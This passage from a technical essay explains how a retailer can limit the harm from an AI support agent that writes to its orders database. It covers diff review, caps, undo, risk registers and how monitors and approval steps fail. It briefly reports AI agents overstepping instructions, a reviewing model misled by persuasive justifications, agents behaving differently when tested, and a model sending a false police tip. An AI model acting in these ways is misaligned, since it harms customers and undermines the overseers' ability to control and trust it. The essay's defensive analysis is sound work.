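A branch also can't show how a change behaves under real load. An update that locks 300 orders could delay customers who are editing those orders in the live database, but a test on a branch without shoppers wouldn't reveal the delay. *BranchBench* assumes that no other users are active, so its tests don't cover this problem.

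Database branching has limits when agents use it heavily. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents at Neon created 20 times as many branches as people did and performed 50 times as many rollbacks. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) describes a benchmark that simulated five applications with heavy agent use on Neon, Xata, Tiger, Dolt and PostgreSQL, and none of the five systems completed it. Some of the simulated agents would need hundreds or thousands of branches for one task. The retailer needs a few a day, so these limits should matter little to it.

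Personal data is a bigger concern, because the branch holds the same names and addresses as the live database and a leak would do the same harm. Masking the addresses would work for a test of the table structure but not for this task, because the agent has to read them. The retailer should give the branch the same narrow grants and row policies as the live database, and delete the branch when the work is done. It must also keep the payments program disconnected from the branch, or a test refund could send real money.

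### What a reviewer has to see

A member of staff reviews the differences between the branch and its parent before any change reaches the live orders. Abdelwahab describes a similar feature at Railway, where changes to a project's infrastructure wait in a batch until the customer reviews and deploys them. The customer can also discard individual changes from the batch.

For the Ashby task, the agent submits this summary: "Corrects the postcode on all open orders in Ashby." It sounds right, but the agent selected the orders with the condition `delivery_address LIKE '%Ashby%'`, which also matches the neighbouring town of Ashby Park. The difference looks like this:

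| Old postcode | New postcode | Orders | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4410 | 4415 | 300 | 24 Mill Road, Ashby |
| 4420 | 4415 | 112 | 3 Elm Street, Ashby Park |

The reviewer needs to see the statement, the affected rows, and the old and new values. A careful reviewer might spot the loose condition in the statement. The number of rows is a second clue, since 412 is well above the 300 the retailer expected. The old and new values make the mistake plain, because the postcode of Ashby Park was not supposed to change. Grouping identical changes, as the table does, saves the reviewer from reading 412 lines, though the full list should be one click away.

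Many approval prompts show only the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed the user a command but not its effect on the files. One such command, `python3 setup.py`, looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

The agent's summary can't replace the difference because the same model makes the change and writes the summary. If the agent treats every address containing "Ashby" as being in Ashby, its summary will repeat the mistake. Anthropic faced the same problem with Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewing model doesn't receive the agent's messages, because a persuasive justification could lead it to a bad decision. When Anthropic included those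 messages along with the results of tool calls, the reviewing model did worse on a test set of overeager actions. A person could be persuaded in the same way. The summary is still useful as a statement of what the agent meant to do, which the person reviewing the change can compare with the rows.

Approval should apply to the exact list of changes on the screen. If the program reran the agent's original statement after approval, the statement could match orders that nobody had reviewed.

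### How carefully people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most prompts are probably for safe commands. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

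Anthropic published these results in support of its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than the retailer's staff would. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within a session. The decline fits the common idea of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts that are nearly always harmless.

A smaller study with no company behind it also found that people approve too much. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3 percent of the unrequested ones, and 12 of the 34 people in that group let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet.

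Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about an action they hadn't requested, they approved it 66.8 percent of the time. Yan's result suggests that the retailer shouldn't rely on staff to refuse each request for an action it never wants to happen. The database role should block such actions.

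Developers describe their own habits more favourably than the experiments do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent that they skim them and 20.6 percent that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6 percent said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain privileges, which is encouraging for a system that asks only about those. People may overstate their own care, so the experiments deserve more weight than the survey.

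The retailer should ask for approval rarely, and only where a person can add something. Reviewing 20 unusual or large changes a day at two minutes each would take staff 40 minutes, while reviewing all 400 writes would take more than 13 hours. Staff may also pay closer attention if they review a whole task at once. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of individual approval prompts, though they may reject some plans because of taste rather than danger.

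The retailer can also test its reviewers the way Anthropic did, by occasionally showing them a wrong change that the system will never apply. If they approve most of these, the approval step gives little protection and the retailer should stop relying on it.

Auto mode's automated reviewer blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment, regardless of session length. But an earlier version missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. These figures come from coding, and a reviewer tuned to shell commands may do worse on refunds and postcodes. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, so the retailer could add a model as a check on bulk corrections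 but should keep human review.

### Caps on rows and rate

A cap limits the damage when the reviewer misses something. Suppose the retailer lets the bulk tool change at most 50 rows per transaction and run at most ten transactions an hour, and suppose staff need four hours to notice a fault and stop the agent. The most that can change in that time is

50 rows × 10 transactions × 4 hours = 2,000 rows.

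Without the caps, one statement could change all 40,000 of a day's orders. The calculation holds however badly the agent behaves, as long as the agent can't change the caps and has no other way to write to the database.

The retailer can enforce both caps in the database function that applies approved changes:

1. The function locks a record of earlier batches, so that two simultaneous calls can't both take the last free place.
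2. It counts the batches from the previous 60 minutes and refuses the new one if there have already been ten.
3. It refuses any batch with more than 50 changes.
4. It applies the changes and adds the batch to the record, in the same transaction.

The word "previous" in the second step matters because a counter that resets on the hour would allow ten batches at 12:59 and ten more at 13:00. A four-hour period starting at 12:59 overlaps five clock hours, so the effective limit would be 2,500 rows.

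The agent's ordinary work needs a separate allowance. Its 400 writes a day average about 17 an hour, so a cap of ten would stop it from answering tickets. The retailer might allow 40 single-row writes an hour, which leaves room for busy periods and adds at most 160 rows over the four hours.

Software for agents can apply a similar cap to files. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects an agent's changes and checks them together before any take effect. In one test, a clean-up command stayed inside the directory where the agent had permission to work, so an ordinary sandbox could have allowed it. Cordon counted the files the command would delete and cancelled the deletion because the number exceeded its threshold.

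Neither cap would have stopped the faulty Ashby correction, which needs only nine batches for its 412 rows. Row counts are also a poor measure of harm, because one change to the stored price formula could do far more damage than 2,000 wrong postcodes. The daily refund limit is set in dollars for this reason.

The calculation also assumes that someone notices the fault after four hours. If nobody notices for three weeks, the same caps allow 252,000 changes. Staff should therefore get an alert when the agent reaches a cap, but a fault that stays below the caps won't trigger one.

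Caps also interfere with legitimate work. A correction to 12,000 orders would take 240 batches and a full day, and a failure halfway would leave half the orders uncorrected. A single transaction would prevent this partial update. For a job this size, an administrator can raise the cap for an hour, as long as the agent can't raise it itself.

### Reversing a committed change

Suppose the reviewer approves all 412 Ashby changes at 11 a.m., and at 3 p.m. warehouse staff ask why the labels for Ashby Park look odd. The transactions have committed, so they can no longer be rolled back, and a point-in-time restore would discard thousands of good orders to repair 112 bad ones.

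A history table allows a much smaller repair. Whenever an address changes, a trigger copies the order number, the old and new addresses, the time and the batch number into this table, where the agent has no permission to write. Staff can then reverse the wrong changes, having marked them in the history table:

```sql
UPDATE shop.orders o
   SET delivery_address = h.old_address
  FROM shop.address_history h
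 WHERE h.marked_wrong
   AND o.order_id = h.order_id
   AND o.delivery_address = h.new_address;
```

This is a compensating transaction, which offsets the effect of one that has already committed. The last line prevents it from overwriting later changes. If six customers have corrected their own addresses since eleven, the statement restores 106 orders and leaves those six alone.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested this approach on SQLite, a small database system. An agent's tool committed each update before it returned, so a later rollback had nothing to cancel. A reverse update from saved values restored the row and left later edits to other rows intact. When someone had since changed the same row, the reverse update matched no rows and preserved the newer value. A cruder undo, dropping a table the agent had created, returned the database to its starting state but destroyed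 a row that someone else had added to the table.

These tests were small and used invented data. Each change finished before the next began, so the tests don't cover what happens if a customer edits an order during the repair. But they show that a successful undo has to preserve later work as well as remove the mistake.

A history table keeps old addresses that customers may have asked the retailer to delete. It also records only changes that fire the trigger, so it can't help if a table owner turns the trigger off or someone deletes the whole storage volume.

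### Money and messages that have already left

The repair fixes 106 addresses in the database, but if nine of those parcels have already left the warehouse, they still carry the wrong labels. Waghmare and Sufi count a change as exactly restorable only if someone saved the earlier state in full, if whoever has to undo it has the authority to write that state back, and if no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. They sort actions into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable at a known cost, hard to recover, and irreversible. The retailer might apply those classes like this:

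| The agent's mistake | What the database can reverse | What remains | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong address, parcel still unpacked | The address | Nothing | Restorable |
| Wrong address, parcel sent | The address | The cost of a second parcel | Compensable |
| Refund recorded but not paid | The refund and the item's total | Nothing | Restorable |
| Refund paid | Only the records | A request for the money back | Hard to recover |
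| Email with another customer's address | Only the stored reply | The recipient has read it | Irreversible |

People can disagree about such labels. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the project's draft ratings with help from an AI model, he agreed with only 75. The retailer should therefore write down how it would reverse each action, and test that procedure.

The two refund rows differ only in whether the payments program has acted, so the retailer can gain time by making that program wait. If the program held each refund for four hours, staff could cancel a wrong one by marking its row as cancelled and reducing the item's refund total in the same transaction. The program would have to claim each refund in the database before sending the money, so that a cancellation and a payment couldn't both succeed. Few customers would notice the wait, since card refunds often take days to arrive.

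Cordon applies the same idea to whole tasks. It keeps an agent's file changes in a separate working copy and puts emails and other outside actions in an outbox. When the task is complete, it checks everything together, including which earlier data influenced each message. It then either makes the changes and releases the messages, or discards both.

Chen and colleagues ran 45 risky tasks, and without protection the harmful effect occurred in all of them. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 beforehand, detected five too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. In a separate test of failed tasks, Cordon undid the agent's changes in a median of about four milliseconds, and work could resume in all 15 trials. The average task took 31 seconds with Cordon, under a policy that granted every approval request, and 26 seconds without it.

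The perfect score warrants some caution because the researchers designed the tasks and the versions of the rival defences. Cordon's undo covers files in the agent's workspace, not a live database that thousands of shoppers are changing. Cordon can't recall a message after releasing it, and it can only hold back actions that pass through it.

When a task can't be held and committed as a whole, its steps have to commit separately. *Revisable by Design* (2026) traces the usual solution to the saga, a pattern that Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987. Each step has a compensating action, and if a later step fails, the system runs those actions in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) describes two versions for agents. In SagaLLM, a language model writes the compensating actions when it plans the task, and in STRATUS, a separate undo agent keeps a list of what has happened. The retailer would do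 better to have programmers write and test these actions in advance, because a model that got the task wrong could get its reversal wrong too.

### Delaying a deletion

A system can delay deletions in the same way as payments. Railway waits 48 hours before deleting a storage volume, which gives the customer time to cancel, and Abdelwahab says the company now delays deleting backups too. Replit keeps a removed production database for seven days, but the customer has to ask Replit's support team to recover it.

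The retailer can do the same for individual rows. Instead of deleting an old ticket, the agent sets a `deleted_at` time, and the shop stops showing the ticket. A nightly program permanently removes it after the waiting period. The agent needs permission to update that one column but should not have permission to delete tickets, and it must not be able to run the nightly program or shorten the wait.

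The waiting period has to be longer than the time it takes someone to notice a mistake. If the agent marks the wrong tickets for deletion at six on a Friday evening, a 48-hour delay ends at six on Sunday evening, 15 hours before staff return at nine on Monday. A week would cover weekends and most holidays, but it would also keep personal data in the database for longer after a customer has asked the retailer to erase it.

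## The risk that remains after the controls

Even when every control the retailer chose is in place and working as designed, the agent can still write 42 Mill Road when the customer lives at number 24. The possibility of this error is part of the residual risk, which is the risk that remains despite those controls.

A missing or broken control can lead to the same wrong address, but staff should fix it rather than treat it as a residual risk. A control is missing if, for example, nobody wrote the trigger that limits the agent to one order per statement. If an administrator has added the agent's role to the group that owns the orders table, a control is broken, because the row policies still exist but no longer restrict the agent. A residual risk remains even when every control works, so somebody has to decide whether to accept it, add another control or take the task away from the agent.

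The chance that the kernel the container runs on has an undiscovered flaw is residual risk, because there is no patch to install. Once someone publishes the flaw, it is no longer residual risk, and staff's failure to patch it is a broken control. The retailer should record the two separately, or a busy team may write "risk accepted" next to a server that only needs an update.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering one set of guidance for security incidents and another for malfunctions and misuse, because a technically secure system can still do harm through wrong outputs or unintended actions.

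### Controls in combination

The number of controls on a write path is a poor measure of the residual risk. The database's limits on address changes cap how many addresses the agent can get wrong, but adding more limits doesn't make any single address more likely to be right.

Controls can make a harmful write less likely, limit its size, shorten the time until someone notices it, or make it reversible. For each route to an asset, the retailer should check which of these its controls do. An emailed reply, for example, can't be reversed, so preventing the mistake matters more.

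Some controls also stop working when another one fails, which a team would miss if it assessed each control separately. If an attacker's code escapes the container and steals the MCP server's database password, the attacker is no longer limited to one customer's rows and can read the delivery address on every order. The refund limits still hold because PostgreSQL enforces them, so the agent's role can refund at most $12,000 a day.

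### Forty wrong records at any time

The following calculation is illustrative, since nobody has measured this agent's error rate. Suppose that 0.5 percent of the agent's 400 daily writes are wrong, and that each error takes 20 days to find. Then the database contains, at any time, about

400 × 0.005 × 20 = 40 wrong records.

The agent adds two wrong records a day, and once the system has run for a while, staff find and correct two a day. By Little's law, the number of wrong records in the database then settles at the daily rate multiplied by the average delay before correction. Halving that delay therefore reduces the number as much as halving the error rate, and it may be easier, because the retailer controls its audits but not the model.

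The average delay can mislead. Suppose customers report nine in ten errors within five days, and the tenth takes 155 days. The average is still 20 days, but of the 40 wrong records, 9 will be reported soon and 31 will stay for months. Staff who judge the agent by complaints will mostly see the errors that are reported quickly. If one error in ten is never found, the total keeps growing, and after a year the database contains 73 permanent errors.

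Twenty days may also be optimistic. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, notes that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days. With that delay, the retailer would have 144 wrong records.

Random checks find individual errors slowly. If about one write in 200 is wrong and staff compare 20 writes a day with the original tickets, they will find an error about every ten days. But after 100 days they will have checked 2,000 writes and found about ten errors, which is enough for a rough estimate of the error rate.

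### Three checks that work like two

A second illustrative calculation concerns checks that fail together. Suppose that two harmful writes a month reach three checks, and that each check misses 10 percent of them. If the checks fail independently, the number that gets through is

2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002 a month,

or one in about 42 years. Now suppose that the writes are undeserved refunds. A second model reads the agent's summary of each one, an employee reads the same summary, and a program looks up the warehouse's record of returned goods. If the summary says that the coffee machine came back, the model and the employee are both likely to believe it. When they always fail together, they count as one check, and the result is

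2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02 a month,

or one in about four years. This is ten times as many, although no individual check has become worse.

Most real cases lie between these two results. In general, the chance that all three miss a harmful write is the chance that the model misses it, times the chance that the employee misses it when the model has, times the chance that the program misses it when both have. If the employee catches half of what the model missed, 0.01 harmful writes a month get through.

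The assumption that the employee misses only 10 percent is also optimistic. In Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command, about 86 percent of the testers let it through. At that rate, about 0.017 writes a month would get through all three checks, even if the checks are independent.

The retailer can make the checks more independent by giving each reviewer different evidence. If the employee sees the customer's message and the affected rows, a false summary no longer misleads both reviewers.

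The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a joint guide by six national cyber agencies, likewise recommends several independent monitors that compare the agent's reports with system logs. It also suggests that agents validate each other's outputs, which is weaker advice unless the agents differ, because two agents that use the same model and read the same ticket can easily make the same mistake.

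Checks can share other causes of failure. One employee may both approve refunds and audit them, or one administrator's password may open both the database and the log. For every pair of checks, the retailer should ask what single event would defeat both.

### The retailer's register

A risk register is a list of the residual risks that an organisation knows about. The retailer's has seven entries:

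| Asset | Actor | Route | Controls | What remains | Owner | Event that reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order accuracy | Agent that errs | Address update under its role | Column grant, packed-order policy, one-row trigger, history table | Real but wrong addresses, among the 40 wrong records | Head of customer support | A new model, or more complaints about addresses |
| Refund records | Customer who lies or injects text | Refund function | Price limit, $100 cap, daily limit, four-hour hold, photograph | False claims of up to $12,000 a day | Finance director | A change to any limit, or a day that reaches half of it |
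| Personal data | Agent that errs | Emailed reply | Queries limited to the ticket's customer | An address sent to a stranger because a ticket was under the wrong customer | Privacy officer | A new table or a new way to send messages |
| Backups | Agent that exceeds its authority | Hosting provider's control plane | Separate backup account, searches for tokens | An unlisted token that can delete every backup | Head of infrastructure | An unknown token, or a breach at the provider |
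| Order records | Employee who approves a bad batch | Bulk tool | List of changed rows, row and rate caps, history table | Up to 2,000 wrong orders in four hours | Head of order fulfilment | A planted error that reviewers approve |
| Credentials | Supplier of a malicious package | Escape from the container | Reviewed packages, security updates, narrow role | An undiscovered flaw that exposes the agent's password and every order's address | Head of security | A published flaw, or another secret on the machine |
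| Availability | Agent that errs | Query that locks the orders table | MCP server cancels transactions after ten seconds | Short delays at checkout | Head of infrastructure | More than a minute of delays in a day |

The column for remaining risk should describe an event and, where possible, its size. A finance director can compare "$12,000 a day" with the cost of an extra member of staff, but can't do that with "low". The event that reopens a risk must be something staff will notice without studying the register, such as a new model version or a number on a dashboard.

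The owner of the remaining risk needs the authority to pay for another control or to switch the agent off. The developer who built the agent is a poor choice because they would have to argue against their own project. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that an organisation's policies define who owns the risk and who is legally accountable.

Finance can accept the refund entry fairly easily because the loss is capped and an ordinary budget can cover it. The emailed address is a smaller event, but it is harder to accept because it harms a customer who had no part in the decision.

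The backup entry is the most worrying. Its likelihood is unknown because it concerns a token that the retailer's search missed, so a score that multiplied likelihood by consequence would rest on a guess. The retailer would do better to reduce the consequence, for example by keeping another copy of the backups with a different company, where the first provider's tokens don't work.

Shorter-lived credentials would help too. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes principles that NIST published on 27 October 2026. Under these principles, an agent has its own identity, and its access is minimal, temporary and revocable. A token that expires after an hour does little harm if it is left in an old settings file. But NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle, and a hosting provider may offer only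 long-lived tokens.

### Testing the register

Each entry depends on claims that may no longer be true, such as that staff can restore the backups or that the role can't change prices. The retailer can test these claims in four ways.

In a quarterly restore drill, an employee who didn't set up the backups restores last night's copy to a separate server and replays the log to a chosen minute. The employee follows the written instructions, records how long the restore takes and counts the orders. The drill should also include a partial repair, such as restoring 100 addresses while keeping changes that customers made later. The payments program must stay disconnected throughout. A message that last night's backup succeeded isn't enough, as GitLab's empty backups show.

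**Attempts to use revoked privileges.** A script can repeat the forbidden actions that staff tried on a test copy before the agent went live. Each attempt should fail and be logged. Staff should rerun the script after every migration, because a migration may add a function that the agent can call. They should also try revoking access while a connection is open, since changing a password in PostgreSQL doesn't close existing connections. The six agencies warn about software that checks permissions only at start-up and keeps using the result after it is out of date.

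Revoked tokens at the hosting provider need to be tested with a request that only lists the volumes. Trying to delete a production volume would also show whether the token still works, but if it does, the test will delete the volume.

Staff plant harmless errors by putting wrong postcodes on test customers' orders, which they mark so that the warehouse never ships them. They then measure how many of these errors the usual checks find, and how soon. If the checks find 18 of 20, the apparent miss rate is 10 percent, but with so few trials the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 32 percent.

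Planted errors can also show whether two checks fail independently. If they do, and each misses 10 of 100 planted errors, about one error should get past both. If both miss the same ten, they probably rely on the same evidence.

A related method is the canary, a planted item that no legitimate task would touch. The retailer could leave a fake provider token in a directory outside the agent's permitted files and raise an alarm if anyone uses it. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that on 16 October 2026 three US agencies recommended canaries for detecting agents that have gained access outside their intended bounds. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now use for AI under an executive order of September 2026.

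Owners should review the affected entries in the risk register whenever the agent gets a new model, tool or grant. Replacing the model makes the measured error rate obsolete, adding a tool may create a route that no entry covers, and a new grant changes what an attacker can do with a stolen password. Owners should also review the register on a fixed date, in case someone has made a change without telling them.

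Incidents and near misses are also reasons for a review, and the retailer should count harmful writes whatever caused them. The US agencies' document defines an "SI control incident" more narrowly, as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies or controls. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies treat an action that results from prompt injection as instructed, so it falls outside the definition. A wrong address that the agent was permitted to write probably does too, since the write bypasses no control. The definition may suit companies that train and test agents, for whom the agencies mainly wrote the document, but a retailer that used it would leave out most of the risks in its own register.

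The document is more useful on restarting after an incident. The agencies advise operators to first confirm that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work, and to resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. For the retailer, this means the owner of the affected entry decides when to restart the agent.

### What a passed test leaves open

Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, is unusually explicit about the limits of a good test result. Agent libOS is a layer of software between an agent and the files, programs and services it uses. It carries out a request only if the agent has permission for that resource, the request stays within any limits set for the task, and any required approval has been given. A separate check controls where data may go.

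In a scripted test of 33 tasks, none of the 119 effects that occurred was unauthorised, and the software refused none of the 119 attempts it should have allowed. With a simple wrapper around the tools, 20 of 29 effects were unauthorised. Zhang nevertheless writes that the results "do not estimate open-world agent risk". The test followed fixed plans, so it shows how the software handled the planned requests but not which requests a model would make.

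The result of 0 out of 119 can't be used to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate because the tasks weren't a random sample. Zhang chose them, and an attacker would choose different ones. In another test, which used a live model, all 12 runs were safe. Even a random sample of 12 safe runs would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22 percent.

Zhang also removed one protection at a time and repeated the scripted test. Without the barrier between different processes' data, 2 of 121 effects were unauthorised. Without the approval step, none of the 118 effects were unauthorised, and all 33 tasks still passed the safety check. The only sign of the missing control was that one task failed its separate check for success. A system can therefore pass every safety check while missing a control. The retailer should switch off each of its own controls on a test copy and confirm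 that at least one test then fails. If none does, the tests don't cover that control.

Several of the limits that Zhang lists match entries in the retailer's register:

- An injected instruction can still lead to a harmful action that the agent has permission to take, such as an undeserved refund.
- The software can't undo irreversible effects outside it or control what a recipient does with data, so it would not help with the emailed address.
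- It doesn't see actions by code that bypasses it, which includes code that has escaped the container or that uses an unlisted token.
- An administrator with direct access to its database can alter the records that it keeps as evidence.

Zhang adds that a refusal shows only that the software refused one particular action, and the same effect may still be possible by another route. In the test for revoked privileges, for example, PostgreSQL's refusal to let the agent's role drop the orders table doesn't show whether the agent could delete the table through the control plane.

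Agents are also difficult to test because a model may behave differently when the situation looks like a test. The six agencies warn of this, and also say that current evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. Test tickets should therefore look like ordinary tickets and be mixed in with them.

### Whether to accept the risk now

On 1 May, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. For repetitive work, they also advise considering simpler solutions, including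 dropping a process that has little value.

The agencies argue that greater autonomy worsens the effects of a design flaw or a wrong setting, and that methods for testing agents are still immature. Until those methods improve, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

On a plain reading, the retailer's agent falls outside this advice because it handles home addresses and sends money. One of the agencies' scenarios closely resembles this case. A company connects an agent for support tickets to a scheduling component and gives it broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component, reaches other agents that handle billing and refunds, and manipulates payments.

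However, the same document contains advice that would be of little use if agents did only low-risk tasks. The agencies recommend temporary credentials for high-impact actions, human approval before critical records are deleted, and approval by several agents and a person for high-stakes decisions. They also describe a phased deployment in which an agent's access and autonomy increase as the operator learns and decrease after failures. They seem to expect some organisations to go beyond low-risk tasks, and to want them to do so slowly.

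The case for granting narrow write access now starts from the claim that risk depends on the access as well as the task. A refund function that can't exceed $100 an item or $12,000 a day, with a four-hour hold before payment, has a known worst case, even though "handling refunds" sounds dangerous. If the agent wrongly changes the address on an unpacked order, the old address can be restored. NIST's principles for agent identity offer some official support for this approach, since they are meant to help organisations adopt agents faster by keeping access small and temporary.

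Supporters can add that withholding write access also carries risk. Employees mistype addresses too, and an agent that can't change the database can still persuade an employee to issue a bad refund. The retailer also can't learn its agent's real error rate until the agent handles real tickets, although staff could apply the changes at first.

The strongest reply is that the worst case is known only for the routes on the list. The $12,000 limit doesn't restrict someone with an unlisted token. Narrow access also tends to grow. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to avoid friction and reviews its permissions only once, and other agents gradually come to trust whatever it does. The risk may also fall on people who didn't accept it. According to the TechRadar article, about half of the recent incidents disclosed by AI companies reached an outside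 party, though this is its author's reading of the reports.

Narrow write access seems defensible for the retailer if it starts with changes that staff can reverse. For a month, the agent could propose 40 address corrections a day, and staff would check and apply each one, which would take about 80 minutes a day at two minutes each. If the error rate is acceptable, the agent could then make those corrections itself, and the retailer could introduce small refunds by the same procedure. The agent should not get general SQL access or any power over backups, however well the trial goes. The retailer would still be going beyond the six agencies' advice on sensitive data, and the owners should record this decision and the reasons for it.

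### NIST's overlays for agents

A company that would rather follow an official list of controls for a single agent can't yet do so. An overlay adapts SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, to a particular technology by selecting and modifying controls, adding guidance and filling in values the catalogue leaves open. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* includes agents that make decisions and act with limited human supervision, which describes the retailer's agent well.

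NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, updated on 20 October 2026, still lists the overlay for single agents as a proposed use case and gives no date for it. The only overlay draft on the page is an annotated outline from January 2026 for predictive AI, which forecasts outcomes or sorts applications. The project began with a concept paper in August 2025 and has since changed its name from COSAiS to COSIS.

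In the meantime, the retailer can use the existing catalogue, which covers access control, logging and backups for ordinary software. A draft overlay for single agents would be a good reason to reopen the whole register, since the overlay may include controls the retailer hasn't considered.
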